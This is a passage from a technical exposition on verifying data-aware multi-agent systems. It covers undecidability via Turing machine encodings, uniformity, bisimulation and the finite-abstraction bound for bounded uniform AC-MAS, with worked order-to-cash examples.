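| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | A, blank, head | A, blank | A, blank |
| Step 1 | B, 1 | B, blank, head | A, blank |
| Step 2 | A, 1, head | A, 1 | A, blank |
| Step 3 | halt, 1 | halt, 1, head | A, blank |

The missing case occurs at cell 2 between steps 1 and 2, when the head is on cell 1 and moves left. At step 3, Q contains "halt" in both the cell the head has left and the cell it has entered. The system can reach the cell the head has left by staying on cell 0 for three transitions.

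The property is EF Q(q_h), where q_h is the halting state. Belardinelli and Lomuscio state as a lemma that the system satisfies this formula if and only if the machine halts. Their published proof is a sketch that relies on the claim that the transition relation faithfully represents the machine's instructions.

With the repairs, the missing argument is an induction on m. The row for step 0 shows the starting configuration. If the row for step m shows the machine's configuration after m steps, then exactly one case applies to each cell, and the row for step m + 1 shows the next configuration. Every entry is reachable, because a run can move n cells to the right and then follow that cell for m steps. The system has no other reachable states, and a new machine state is added to Q only when the machine enters it. So "halt" appears in a reachable state if and only if the machine halts.

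The tables omit some of the information that determines a transition. In the example, D(0, 1) contains the numbers 0 and 1, the machine state B and the symbol 1. These tables don't show that the head is on cell 1 and about to move left. The transition relation can still give the right successor, because it may be any computable relation between instances. A program that computes the successor of D(n, m) can simulate the machine for m steps from its start to find the head's position.

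### A step counter in place of the tape

If the transition relation can rerun the machine, the system doesn't need cells. A simplified version of the construction has two one-column tables, Step and State. After m transitions, Step contains the number m, and State contains the machine's state after m steps. Once the machine has halted, State keeps the value "halt" while the number in Step continues to grow.

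For the same machine, the run begins as follows:

| Step | State |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | B |
| 2 | A |
| 3 | halt |
| 4 | halt |

This system is 2-bounded and has only one run. It satisfies EF State(halt) if and only if the machine halts, so a decision procedure for 2-bounded systems would decide the halting problem. The system also has a finite description. To check whether one instance is a successor of another, a program checks that their step numbers are m and m + 1, runs the machine for m + 1 steps and compares the machine states.

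The linked tape's tables held the whole configuration, but the tables here hold no tape symbols or head position. The computation now takes place in the transition relation, which reconstructs the configuration from the number m.

This works because a transition can depend on which number is present. Suppose the constants are A, B and "halt". The states at steps 0 and 2 are then isomorphic, since each contains one number and the machine state A, but the first leads to B and the second leads to "halt". Making 0 a constant would make these two states non-isomorphic, but a longer run can have the same problem at later steps, and only finitely many numbers can be constants.

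Keeping one state for each pattern therefore fails. In the example, it would give a graph with three nodes, A, B and "halt", and arrows from A to both B and "halt". The formula EX State(halt) would be true at the start of this graph, but it is false in the real system. There is also no general method for drawing the graph, because finding out whether it has an arrow into "halt" requires knowing whether the machine ever halts.

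Belardinelli and Lomuscio conclude that bounded systems do not in general have finite abstractions. For example, their one-value counter satisfies the formula AG ( ∃x P(x) ∧ ∀x ( P(x) → AX AG ¬P(x) ) ), which means that P is never empty and that a value in P at one step is never in P at a later step. No system with finitely many states satisfies this formula, because every infinite run of such a system visits some state twice, and any value in P at the first visit is in P again at the second. So no finite system satisfies exactly the same formulas as the counter, even though the counter is 1-bounded.

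### How much arithmetic a transition needs

The problem remains undecidable even if we exclude actions that rerun a Turing machine from its start, which may be unrealistic for a database, and allow only very simple transitions. Two-counter machines, whose halting problem is undecidable, only add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or test whether it is zero. A system can store each counter as a single value instead of as a number of rows, so the two counters and the machine state need only three one-column tables and at most three values in each state.

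Operations like these occur in ordinary business software. A warehouse system might store two stock levels, raise them with deliveries, lower them with sales, and start a different process when one reaches zero. Queries that only look up values and compare them for equality cannot do this, because equality shows only that 5 and 6 are different, not that 6 comes after 5.

Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues note that all state-based systems specified in a logical formalism, such as the situation calculus, behave the same way when their values are renamed. Belardinelli and Lomuscio still expect many practical systems to fall outside this class, including some written in GSM.

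As in the encoding with a linked tape, the formula is a reachability sentence that carries no value from one state to another, so the problem remains undecidable for bounded systems even without quantification across time. The 2013 paper gives a check for universal formulas on such systems that can confirm them but not refute them. A full decision procedure that covers reachability requires restrictions on the transitions as well as on the size of the states.

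## Behaviour that does not depend on which values are present

The proofs that model checking is undecidable for bounded systems use transitions that depend on which number a state contains. Belardinelli and colleagues rule out such transitions by requiring systems to be uniform, which means that every one-to-one renaming of values preserves the transitions if it leaves the constants fixed.

### States with the same pattern

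Two local states l and l′ are *isomorphic*, written l ≃ l′, if such a renaming turns the tables of l into the tables of l′. Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a two-column table P₁, a one-column table P₂ and a single constant, b:

| State | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| l | (a, b), (b, d) | a |
| l′ | (c, b), (b, e) | c |
| l″ | (f, d), (d, e) | f |

Renaming a to c and d to e turns l into l′. Turning l into l″ would also require renaming b to d, which isn't allowed because b is a constant. So l is isomorphic to l′ but not to l″. If b were an ordinary value, all three states would be isomorphic.

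In the order-to-cash scenario, the status words are constants. Two states that differ only in the id of a pending order are therefore isomorphic, but a state with a pending order is not isomorphic to one where the order is paid.

Two global states are isomorphic only if the same renaming works for every agent. Suppose that in one state the customer and the manufacturer both have order k7, and in another the customer has k7 and the manufacturer has m3. Each agent's tables in the first state are isomorphic to its tables in the second. But the global states are not isomorphic, because the renaming would have to map k7 to itself for the customer and to m3 for the manufacturer.

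Isomorphic states satisfy the same first-order sentences. The 2013 preprint by Belardinelli and colleagues proves this by induction on the formula. A row is in a table exactly when the renamed row is in the corresponding table. Equalities keep their truth value because the renaming is one-to-one. The induction step for quantifiers holds because they range over the active domain, and the renaming pairs the values of the two active domains. If a formula has free variables, their values have to be renamed too. For example, P₂(x) is true in l when x is a, and in l′ when x is c.

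### Values that persist through a transition

To compare two transitions, it is not enough to compare their first states with each other and their second states with each other. Consider two changes to the table of purchase orders:

| | PO before | PO after |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | (k7, lamp, 90, pending) | (k7, lamp, 90, paid) |
| Replacement | (k7, lamp, 90, pending) | (m3, lamp, 90, paid) |

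The two cases have identical tables before the change and isomorphic tables after it, but the original order remains in the first case, while a different order has replaced it in the second.

The *joined instance* s ⊕ t captures this difference. For each relation symbol P, it stores the table from s under P and the table from t under a primed copy, P′. A renaming of s ⊕ t therefore applies to both states at once. In the payment, k7 occurs in both PO and PO′, whereas in the replacement, PO contains k7 and PO′ contains m3. No renaming turns k7 into two different values, so the joined instances are not isomorphic.

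### Uniform systems

An AC-MAS is *uniform* if it meets two conditions for all reachable states s, t and s′ and every possible global state t′, reachable or not:

1. If an action leads from s to t, and s ⊕ t ≃ s′ ⊕ t′, then the same action with its parameters renamed accordingly leads from s′ to t′.
2. If s ∼ᵢ t, and s ⊕ t ≃ s′ ⊕ t′, then s′ ∼ᵢ t′.

According to a 2012 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues, a uniform system cannot distinguish states that have the same constants and "the same pattern of data".

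Since t′ can be any global state over the schema, the first condition requires many transitions to exist. Suppose the customer can create an order with the id r9, which is neither a constant nor in the current tables. Swapping r9 with another such value leaves the current state unchanged and changes the id in the next state. The customer must therefore be able to create the order with any such value as its id.

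Most of the second condition holds automatically, because if agent i has the same tables in s and t, it still does after the same renaming is applied to both. But knowledge concerns only reachable states, so t′ must also be reachable. Belardinelli and colleagues show that this follows from the first condition if all values in the initial state are constants. They take a run from s₀ to t and extend the renaming to all the values that appear in it. The renaming leaves s₀ unchanged and, by the first condition, turns each transition into another transition of the system, so the renamed run leads from s₀ to t′.

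Without the assumption about initial values, the second condition can fail. Suppose the environment's table P contains only 1 at first, and the only possible change is to empty it. An agent whose own table is always empty cannot tell these two states apart. If 1 is not a constant, the second condition requires that the agent also cannot tell the empty state from the state where P contains 3, which is unreachable. The first condition still holds, because renaming 1 gives no other reachable state that a transition could start from.

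Database theory has a similar condition on queries, called genericity, where a query is a function that takes a database instance and returns a table. In *Expressiveness and Complexity*, a part of their textbook *Foundations of Databases* (1995), Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu call a query q *C-generic*, for a finite set C of constants, if ρ(q(I)) = q(ρ(I)) for every instance I and every permutation ρ of the domain that fixes every constant in C. This means that renaming the data before running the query gives the same result as renaming the answer afterwards. For example, a query for all the points of a graph that lie on a cycle is generic, but a query for the first point in the computer's stored representation is not, because its answer depends on how the machine encodes the data.

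Chandra and Harel (1980), in *Computable Queries for Relational Data Bases*, had already required every computable query to preserve isomorphisms. They pointed out that a query for the youngest employees fails this test if the database lists ages but has no table that orders them, since 30 and 40 are then just two different values.

Uniformity applies the same idea to transitions, but unlike a generic query, a transition can introduce new values. Suppose the answer to a C-generic query contained a value v that is neither in the input nor in C. Swapping v with a value outside the input, C and the answer leaves the input unchanged, so the answer should also stay the same. But the swap removes v from the answer, which is a contradiction. In a uniform system, the same swap only shows that there is another successor, which is not a contradiction because a state can have many successors.

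### Matching two systems step by step

A finite system can stand in for an infinite one only if the two behave alike. The usual way to make this precise is a *bisimulation*, which pairs states of the two systems so that each can match the other's moves. Belardinelli and colleagues adapt this notion to databases by adding joined instances. A relation R between the states of two systems is a *simulation* if three things hold whenever R relates s to s′:

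1. s ≃ s′.
2. For every t with s → t, there is a t′ with s′ → t′ and s ⊕ t ≃ s′ ⊕ t′, and R relates t to t′.
3. For every agent i and every t with s ∼ᵢ t, there is a t′ with s′ ∼ᵢ t′ and s ⊕ t ≃ s′ ⊕ t′, and R relates t to t′.

R is a bisimulation if both R and its reverse are simulations. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their initial states.

The 2014 article and the 2013 preprint have "t ∼ᵢ t′" in the third clause, which is evidently a misprint for s′ ∼ᵢ t′. The states t and t′ belong to different systems, and the proofs use the relation between s′ and t′. The 2012 paper states the clause correctly.

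Bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas in logics without quantifiers, but not always in FO-CTLK, as Belardinelli and colleagues show with two small systems. Both have a single one-column table P, values from the natural numbers, and no constants. Each state contains one number, starting with 1. One system, the counter, replaces n with n + 1 at each step, and the other, the cycle, alternates between 1 and 2.

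| Step | Counter | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

We can show that the systems are bisimilar by relating {n} in the counter to {1} in the cycle if n is odd, and to {2} if n is even. Related states are isomorphic because each contains a single value that is not a constant. Every transition in either system replaces that value with a different one, so the joined instances are also isomorphic. The third clause holds because the only agent has the whole state as its local state, so it can tell any two different states apart.

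Now take the part of the earlier formula for the one-value counter that forbids values to return:

AG ∀x ( P(x) → AX AG ¬P(x) )

It is true in the counter and false in the cycle, where 1 returns after two steps.

The bisimulation misses this difference because it allows a new renaming at every step. The renaming for the first transition sends 1 to 1 and 2 to 2, and the renaming for the next sends 2 to 2 and 3 to 1. Each renaming is one-to-one, and they agree on 2, but together they send both 1 and 3 to 1. The formula binds x to 1 at step 0 and uses it again at step 2, so it depends on comparing 1 with 3, and neither joined instance contains both values.

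Joining more states at a time would not solve the problem. If the joined instances covered k consecutive states, a cycle through k different values would still match the counter. The example also works with constants. If 1 is a constant, the system that runs through 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, … is bisimilar to the counter and still makes the formula false.

### How uniformity keeps track of values

Neither the counter nor the cycle is uniform over the natural numbers. Both have a transition from {1} to {2}, so uniformity would also require one from {1} to {3}.

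In a different system, each transition may replace the value in P with any different value. This system is uniform over both the natural numbers and the three-value domain {1, 2, 3}, and the two versions are bisimilar. Suppose that a run of the infinite version goes through 1, 2 and 3, and that a formula has bound x to 1 at the start. The finite version can match the first two states with 1 and 2. For the next state, bisimulation would allow a return to 1, since this also replaces the old value with a different one. But then P(x) would be true in the finite version and false in the infinite one. By uniformity, if the finite version can go from 2 to 1, it can also go from 2 to 3. Choosing 3 makes P(x) false in both versions.

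This choice requires a spare value. Over the domain {1, 2}, the system is still uniform and bisimilar to the version over the natural numbers, but from 2 it can only return to 1. So the formula AG ∀x ( P(x) → AX AX P(x) ) is true over {1, 2}, although it is false over the natural numbers. Bisimilar uniform systems satisfy the same FO-CTLK formulas only if their domains contain enough values.

Within one uniform system over an infinite domain, any two isomorphic reachable states are bisimilar. Belardinelli and colleagues prove this by showing that isomorphism is itself a bisimulation. Let s ≃ s′, and suppose that an action leads from s to t. The renaming from s to s′ may not cover all the values in t or all the action's parameters, but since the domain is infinite, we can extend it to these values and keep it one-to-one. Applying the extended renaming to t gives a state t′ that is isomorphic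 to t, with s ⊕ t ≃ s′ ⊕ t′. Uniformity then gives a transition from s′ to t′. The argument for indistinguishable states is the same, but uses the second condition of uniformity instead of the first. Since isomorphism is symmetric, the reverse relation is also a simulation.

The extension sometimes has to avoid a value that is already taken. Suppose s contains only order k7, s′ contains only order m3, and the two orders have the same details. In s, the customer creates a second order with the id m3. The renaming already maps k7 to m3, so it must map the new id to a different value, such as k7. With that choice, the matching action in s′ creates an order with the id k7.

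The step counter fails this test, because its isomorphic states at steps 0 and 2 have successors that are not isomorphic.

### What a uniform system cannot do

If every state consists of a single value in P and there are no constants, a uniform system that allows even one change of value must allow every change from every reachable state. There are therefore only three kinds of uniform system: the value always stays the same, it always changes to an arbitrary different value, or it may do either. A system that adds one to the value is not uniform, because it allows the change from 5 to 6 but not the change from 5 to 7.

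Constants are a limited exception. A counter that goes from 0 to 100 and then stops is uniform if all 101 numbers are constants, because renaming cannot change constants. There are only finitely many constants, so this does not work for a counter without an upper limit. A uniform system can also represent a number by the number of rows in a table, but its states then grow with the number represented.

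Uniformity also rules out comparing arbitrary numbers by size. The order-to-cash example in the 2012 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues breaks this rule, because the manufacturer may create a work order only if the cost of the material is at most the customer's offer and the offer is at most the price. Suppose neither 60 nor 90 is a constant. The action is possible when the cost is 40, the offer is 60 and the price is 90. Swapping 60 and 90 gives a state with an offer of 90 and an action with a price of 60, which the condition forbids. The paper's result that first-order conditions make a system uniform does not cover this case, because its first-order language has no symbol for "at most". The 2014 article describes the corresponding action without the comparison. An agent could store the order of prices in a table, as in Chandra and Harel's example of ages, but a finite table covers only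 finitely many prices.

Uniformity also makes it hard to model the many real databases that never give a deleted record's id to a new record. Suppose again that there are no constants and that {1} → {2} is a transition. In the joined instance, P contains 1 and P′ contains 2. Swapping 1 and 2 gives the joined instance of {2} and {1}. The state {2} is reachable, so by uniformity {2} → {1} is also a transition, and the value 1 can return immediately after it disappears. If 1 is a constant, this argument does not apply, but a transition {2} → {3} implies {3} → {2} in the same way.

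The argument also works for larger tables. Suppose a transition introduces a new value c, and an old value a is no longer in the current tables. If neither is a constant, swapping them leaves the current state unchanged, so another transition introduces a instead of c. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015), which studies systems specified in a logic of actions, attributes a related limitation to generic transition systems being essentially unable to refer to objects outside the current active domain.

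The order-to-cash scenario has this property. The 2014 article describes the id of a new purchase order as "fresh", but the formal condition requires only that no order in the current table has that id. After the customer deletes order k7, a new order can have the id k7. The formula that follows a material order until its purchase order ships identifies the purchase order over time only by its id and product code. If the customer deletes the original purchase order and a new one for the same product gets the same id, shipping the new one makes the formula true.

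A uniform system can prevent ids from recurring by keeping every used id in its tables. The linked tape that encodes a Turing machine does this, because it never deletes a cell. A b-bounded system cannot do this indefinitely, because once a run has used more than b ids, at least one of them is missing from the current tables. The next new record can reuse that id unless it is a constant.

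## Why a bounded and uniform system has an equivalent finite one

A uniform system over a finite domain needs spare values to imitate one over an infinite domain. The spare values stand for new values that appear in the infinite system. Boundedness limits how many are needed, and Belardinelli and colleagues calculated a sufficient number.

Their theorem concerns a b-bounded and uniform AC-MAS P over an infinite domain U, an FO-CTLK formula φ, and a domain U′ that contains all the constants and satisfies

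|U′| ≥ 2b + |Con| + max{ |var(φ)|, N }

Under these conditions, for every abstraction P′ of P over U′, P ⊨ φ if and only if P′ ⊨ φ. Con is the set of constants and var(φ) is the set of variables in φ. N is the sum, over all agents, of the largest number of parameters in any of the agent's action types.

An *abstraction* P′ of P over U′ has the same schemas, action types and initial state as P. It has a transition from s′ to t′ exactly when some one-to-one renaming that leaves the constants fixed turns a transition of P, together with its action's parameters, into that transition. If U′ is finite, P′ has finitely many states.

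The constants must include every value in the initial state and every value named in φ. A uniform system stays uniform when constants are added, because fewer renamings then have to preserve the transitions.

### What the terms of the sum count

The term 2b covers the two states in a transition, each with at most b values. The term |Con| covers the constants, each of which has to keep its own name even when it occurs in neither state. Variables need room because they can hold values that have left the tables, such as the id of a deleted order. Action parameters need room because they may not occur in either state.

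The sum takes the maximum of the last two numbers because no part of the proof uses both. One part shows that P and P′ are bisimilar, which involves actions but no formula. The other shows that bisimilar uniform systems agree on φ, where the action parameters no longer matter.

Suppose a designer limits the order-to-cash system to 40 values per state. The status words are eight constants, and the initial catalogues add ten more if they list two products and three materials, all with different budgets and costs. The customer's longest action has two parameters, the manufacturer's has two and the supplier's has one, so N is 5. The formula that follows a material order until its purchase order ships has five variables. The sum is 80 + 18 + 5 = 103, so 103 values can replace the infinite set of strings.

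This number is sufficient but not always necessary, because the sum counts a constant again whenever it occurs in a table, and the proof only needs to count each distinct value once. In the example, the ten catalogue values are in every state, so each state has at most 30 others, and 18 + 60 + 5 = 83 values are enough.

The 2013 preprint by Belardinelli and colleagues has the same sum. Their 2012 paper has a shorter one, 2b + |Con| + |var(φ)|. This sum does not include N because they build the finite system by giving each transition a new action without parameters. N reappears later in that paper, when they describe systems by programs whose actions have parameters.

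### Matching the values that variables hold

Isomorphism compares only the tables of two states, but whether a formula is true also depends on what its free variables stand for. The proof therefore uses *equivalent assignments*. Let σ be an assignment for a state s of P, and σ′ an assignment for a state s′ of P′. They are equivalent for φ if there is a one-to-one renaming γ that

- leaves the constants fixed and turns the tables of s into those of s′, and
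- sends σ(x) to σ′(x) for every free variable x of φ.

The renaming γ covers the values of the free variables even when they no longer occur in any table.

Suppose that x holds the id of an order that the customer has deleted. In the infinite system this id is a2, and the only current order is k7. In the finite system x holds k7, and the only current order is m3. If the two orders have the same details, the assignments are equivalent, with γ sending a2 to k7 and k7 to m3. Now the customer creates a second order in the infinite system, and the finite system has to match it:

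| | Infinite system | Finite system |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted order that x holds | a2 | k7 |
| Current order | k7 | m3 |
| Second order, if its id is new | r9 | any id except k7, m3 and the constants |
| Second order, if the deleted id returns | a2 | k7 |

The central lemma is that such a match always exists if U′ is large enough. Suppose that P and P′ are bisimilar and uniform, that s and s′ are bisimilar states with equivalent assignments, and that s → t. If U′ has at least as many values as there are in s, t, Con and the free variables taken together, then s′ has a successor t′ that is bisimilar to t, and the same assignments are equivalent with respect to t and t′.

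We construct t′ by renaming the values of t. If γ is defined on a value, we replace that value with its image under γ. We replace each remaining value with a different element of U′ that γ does not use. The condition on the size of U′ ensures that there are enough such elements.

It remains to show that s′ → t′ is a transition of P′. Bisimulation gives some successor t″ of s′ for which s′ ⊕ t″ is isomorphic to s ⊕ t. This t″ might be unsuitable, for instance because its second order has the id k7 although r9 is new. But s′ ⊕ t″ and s′ ⊕ t′ are both isomorphic to s ⊕ t, and hence to each other. Since P′ is uniform and s′ → t″ is one of its transitions, so is s′ → t′. Isomorphic states of a uniform system are bisimilar, so t′ is bisimilar to t″. Since t″ is bisimilar to t, t′ is also bisimilar to t.

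The same argument works for a step from s to a state that some agent cannot distinguish from it.

### From one step to whole formulas

Applying the lemma repeatedly gives every run of P a matching run of P′ on which the assignments stay equivalent at every point. The renaming can change from point to point, but it must always agree on the values of the free variables. The bisimulation between the counter and the two-value cycle had no such requirement, so it could match both the counter's 1 and its 3 with the cycle's 1 while x still held the value 1.

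The renaming can drop a value once it has left the tables and no variable holds it. A run can go through infinitely many values, but only a limited number matter at any one step, so a fixed finite domain is enough for runs of any length.

To cover knowledge inside temporal operators and the reverse, Belardinelli and colleagues prove this for runs that mix ordinary transitions with steps to indistinguishable states. An induction on the structure of φ then shows that φ has the same truth value in s under σ as in s′ under σ′:

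- **First-order formulas.** Isomorphic states agree on these if the values of the free variables are renamed along with the tables, which γ ensures.
- **∀x ψ.** For each value u in the tables of s, γ gives a value γ(u) in the tables of s′, and every value in the tables of s′ arises in this way. If x holds u in one system and γ(u) in the other, the assignments are equivalent for ψ, and the induction hypothesis applies.
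- **AX ψ.** Suppose it is true in s but false in s′. Then s′ has a successor in which ψ is false. The lemma, applied from P′ to P, gives a matching successor of s. By the induction hypothesis ψ is false there too, which is a contradiction.
- **E ψ U χ.** Take a run from s on which χ is true at some point k and ψ at all points before it. The matching run from s′ has the same truth values at each point, because the assignments are equivalent all along it.
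- **A ψ U χ.** If this is false in s′, some run from s′ violates it. The matching run from s violates it at the same points.
- **Kᵢ ψ and C ψ.** The argument for AX applies, with steps to indistinguishable states in place of transitions. For C there can be a chain of such steps.

The published proof assumes that no formula quantifies the same variable twice and renames variables where necessary. Renaming could increase |var(φ)|, and the sum computed from the original formula would then be too small for the renamed one. Bounded systems don't require this renaming. If φ has k distinct variables, every subformula has at most k free variables, so 2b + |Con| + k values are enough at every stage of the induction, even if φ uses the same variable many times.

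Belardinelli and colleagues show, as a corollary, that one abstraction works for all formulas with at most k distinct variables, however long the formulas are. In the order-to-cash example, N is 5, so a domain of 103 values works for every formula with up to five variables, provided the formula mentions no new constants.

### Why the abstraction is bisimilar to the original

The induction assumes that P and P′ are bisimilar. To prove this, Belardinelli and colleagues relate each state of P to all the states of P′ that are isomorphic to it.

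Let s be isomorphic to s′, and let an action lead from s to t. We extend the renaming from s to s′ to cover the values in t and the action's parameters. The values in s and t, the parameters and the constants number at most 2b + |Con| + N, so U′ has enough elements for them. The renamed action is a transition of P′ by the definition of an abstraction. This direction does not require P to be uniform.

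The other direction uses uniformity. A transition s′ → t′ of P′ is a renamed copy of some transition of P, but that transition may start from a different state s″ that is isomorphic to s. Since P is uniform, it also has a matching transition from s.

Every abstraction is uniform, even if the original system is not. For example, suppose a counter starts at 1 and 1 is a constant. Because the counter has the transition {2} → {3}, its abstraction can go from any value other than 1 to any different value other than 1, so it has transitions that the counter lacks.

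Knowledge requires one more step. If an agent cannot distinguish s from a reachable state t, the matching state t′ has to be reachable in P′, but the path to t in P may go through more values than U′ contains. The proof renames this path from its end to its beginning. Consider again the system that replaces the single value in P with any different value at each step, now starting from the constant 1. Let U′ be {1, 2, 3, 4}, and take the path

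{1} → {7} → {9} → {2}

We keep the last state and rename 9 to 3, which differs from 2. Then we rename 7 to 4, which differs from 3. This gives the path {1} → {4} → {3} → {2}, which stays inside U′. We could also have renamed 7 to 2, since only neighbouring states have to fit together. The renamed path still begins in the initial state because all the values there are constants.

### A domain with one value too few

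Over the domain {1, 2}, the replacement system already gave a wrong answer. With 1 as a constant, even three values can be too few. The system is 1-bounded, and its only action, replace(x), has one parameter. For a formula with one variable, the theorem requires 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 values. Take the formula

EX ∃x ( P(x) ∧ EX ( ¬P(1) ∧ ¬P(x) ∧ EX ( ¬P(1) ∧ ¬P(x) ) ) )

The formula means that the system can move to some value x and then pass through two more states that contain neither 1 nor x. This is true over the natural numbers, for instance on a run that begins 1, 2, 3, 4. It is false over {1, 2, 3}. If x is 2, the next value has to be 3, and the one after that has to be 1 or 2. The case x = 3 is similar. The formula is true again over {1, 2, 3, 4}.

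Four values matter at the last step (the constant 1, the value of x, the current value and the next value), so the three-value domain is too small.

With n variables, a similar formula can bind n different values one after another and then require two more new ones. It is true over the natural numbers but false over any domain with fewer than n + 3 values, and n + 3 is exactly what the theorem requires. No smaller sum would therefore work for all systems and formulas.

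It also follows that no single finite system agrees with this infinite one on every formula, so the abstraction has to depend on the formula, or at least on its number of variables. Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *On First-Order µ-Calculus over Situation Calculus Action Theories*, credit this kind of result to earlier work, including *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*.

A domain can also be too small for the actions. Suppose the action pick(x, y, z) takes the place of replace(x). It puts x in the table, but the agent can perform it only if x, y, z and the current value are all different. The agent can also skip. The formula EX ¬P(1) is true over the natural numbers but false over {1, 2, 3}, where the agent can never perform pick because it needs four different values. The formula has no variables, so without the term N the theorem would require only three values. With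 N = 3 it requires six, although four are enough for this formula.

### Existence, construction and decidability

Belardinelli and colleagues show as a corollary that for every b-bounded, uniform system and every formula, there is a finite system that gives the same answer. The existence of such a system does not by itself give an algorithm. For example, for every Turing machine there is a one-state system that satisfies State(halt) if and only if the machine halts. Its State table contains "halt" if the machine halts and is empty otherwise, but no program can determine, for every machine, which table is the right one.

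The definition of an abstraction does not directly give an algorithm either. To check whether s′ → t′ is a transition of P′, a program would have to look for a matching transition among the infinitely many in P. It could confirm a match, but it might search forever if there is none.

Uniformity makes the search unnecessary. Belardinelli and colleagues remark that U′ can be any finite subset of U that contains the constants and is large enough, and that P′ can then be the restriction of P to U′. If some transition of P turns into s′ → t′ under a renaming, then s′ → t′ is itself a transition of P, because P is uniform. A program therefore needs to test only that one transition. It can construct the abstraction and use it as follows:

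1. Calculate the required size from b, the constants, the formula and N.
2. Choose that many values from U, including all the constants.
3. Starting from s₀, try every joint action with parameters from U′ and every global state over U′ as a possible successor. Keep the transitions that P allows, and repeat this for each new state.
4. Check the formula on the resulting finite system.

Step 3 ends because there are finitely many states and ground actions over U′. For the replacement system over {1, 2, 3, 4}, it produces four states and twelve transitions.

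The procedure requires b to be known, because the size of U′ depends on it. It also requires a program that takes two states and a joint action and always determines whether the action can lead from the first state to the second. A program that only lists the possible successors is not enough, because the list can be infinite and may never show that a particular state is not a successor.

*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* gives a different construction for systems with a known bound, building the finite system state by state. The procedure takes a state whose successors are still missing, chooses a finite set of objects and computes the successors. If a suitable isomorphic state is already present, the procedure adds only a transition to that state. The resulting system does not depend on the formula, but it gives the right answer only for formulas that do not refer to a value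 after it leaves the tables.

The four steps above make model checking decidable for uniform AC-MAS with a known bound and testable transitions. The algorithm assumes that its input is uniform, because no program can check this for arbitrary computable transitions. For instance, the transitions from a state containing the number n could depend on whether a given Turing machine halts within n steps, and otherwise be the same for all n. Deciding whether such systems are uniform would solve the halting problem. Systems with first-order conditions and effects don't need this check because they are always uniform.

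Calvanese and colleagues extended the method from CTL to the µ-calculus, a temporal logic that includes CTL and defines properties by repeatedly applying "in some next state" and "in every next state". Quantifiers in that result range over the active domain. *First-order μ-calculus over generic transition systems and applications to the situation calculus* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) then let quantifiers range over all of U. For a given finite set of variables, a bounded and uniform system still has a finite abstraction that preserves the truth of every formula with those variables. Restricting quantifiers to the active domain is therefore convenient but not necessary for decidability in these systems.

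### Formulas that no bounded, uniform system satisfies

Some formulas are true only in systems with infinitely many states. The theorem implies that such a formula is false in every bounded, uniform system. If it were true in one, it would also be true in a finite abstraction of that system.

An example is the formula for the one-value counter, which says that P is never empty and no value returns:

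AG ( ∃x P(x) ∧ ∀x ( P(x) → AX AG ¬P(x) ) )

For a bounded and uniform system, we can also say how soon a run can violate the formula. Let m be the size of U′ that the theorem requires for this formula. If P is never empty on a run of the restricted system, at least two of the run's first m + 1 states share a value of P, since only m values are available. The restricted system is part of the original, so the original has the same run and can violate the formula within m transitions.

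A weaker formula allows a value to stay for a while, or even to leave and return, as long as it eventually disappears for good:

AG ( ∃x P(x) ∧ ∀x ( P(x) → AF AG ¬P(x) ) )

In a finite system, a run can contain only finitely many values. If each of them eventually disappeared for good, P would be empty from some point on, so no finite system satisfies this formula either. A designer therefore cannot use a bounded and uniform system to keep a list of open orders that is never empty and from which every order id eventually disappears for good. Some runs of such a system may behave this way, but the formula requires that, for each id, there is a point after which no continuation can bring it back.

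Both conditions are necessary for this conclusion. The counter is bounded but not uniform, and it satisfies both formulas. Another system that satisfies them stores every old value in a second table and puts into P only values that are in neither table. This system is uniform but not bounded.

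## From a program to a decision procedure, and its cost

The procedure for bounded, uniform systems must test whether a joint action can lead from one state to another. Belardinelli and colleagues provide this test by describing systems with *artifact-centric programs*, in which first-order formulas determine when agents may act and what their actions change.

### Preconditions and postconditions

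An artifact-centric program consists of a database schema, an interpretation domain, a program for each agent, and a set of postconditions. An agent's program lists its local schema, its initial tables and its actions. Each action has a *precondition*, which is a first-order formula over the agent's own tables, and the formula's free variables are parameters of the action. In the order-to-cash scenario, the manufacturer may perform doneMO(id) if ∃pc, p MO(id, pc, p, preparation) is true in its tables. The supplier may perform acceptMO(id) if its own tables satisfy the same formula with "submitted" in place of "preparation".

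A *postcondition* belongs to a joint action, because several agents can change the same table at once. It is a first-order formula over all the agents' tables before the action and primed copies that represent the tables after it. In an earlier example, the customer created a purchase order while the manufacturer finished material order m₁ and the supplier accepted m₂. The postcondition of this joint action describes those changes and requires everything else to stay the same. It also sets the new order's offer to the product's budget, forbids two rows of a PO table from having the same id, and leaves the material order unchanged if m₁ and m₂ are the same order.

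In the published formula, the part about unchanged material orders exempts m₁ but not m₂, so m₂ would have to both change and stay the same. Requiring the order to differ from m₂ as well fixes this. Counting "skip", the customer and the manufacturer have five actions each and the supplier has four, so a complete program needs 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 postconditions, of which the article gives this one.

A program generates an AC-MAS as follows. A joint action with parameter values u leads from s to t if three conditions hold:

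1. Each agent's precondition is true in its local state.
2. Every value in t is in s, is one of the values u, or is a constant in the postcondition.
3. The joined instance s ⊕ t satisfies the postcondition.

Under the second condition, a new order id can enter the tables only as a parameter. Each ground action therefore has finitely many possible results, even when its postcondition does not fully determine which one occurs.

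### Why every program generates a uniform system

Suppose a joint action leads from s to t, and a renaming that leaves the constants fixed turns s ⊕ t into s′ ⊕ t′. To prove uniformity, we have to show that the renamed action leads from s′ to t′. We first extend the renaming to any parameter values that occur in neither s nor t.

The three conditions then still hold after the renaming. The preconditions are first-order formulas, so they have the same truth value in s under the old parameters as in s′ under the renamed ones. The same argument applies to the postcondition, which is a first-order formula about the joined instance. Every value in t′ comes from s′, the renamed parameters or the constants, because the renaming applies to all values in the same way. The requirement on knowledge also holds, because the constants of a program include all the values in its initial state.

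Belardinelli and colleagues say in their overview that programs generate exactly the uniform systems, but their lemma proves only that every system generated by a program is uniform. The converse fails in general. For example, a uniform system can include an action that is possible only when a table has an even number of rows, but no first-order formula expresses evenness for tables of every size. In a bounded system, a formula can express it by listing the finitely many patterns with an even number of rows.

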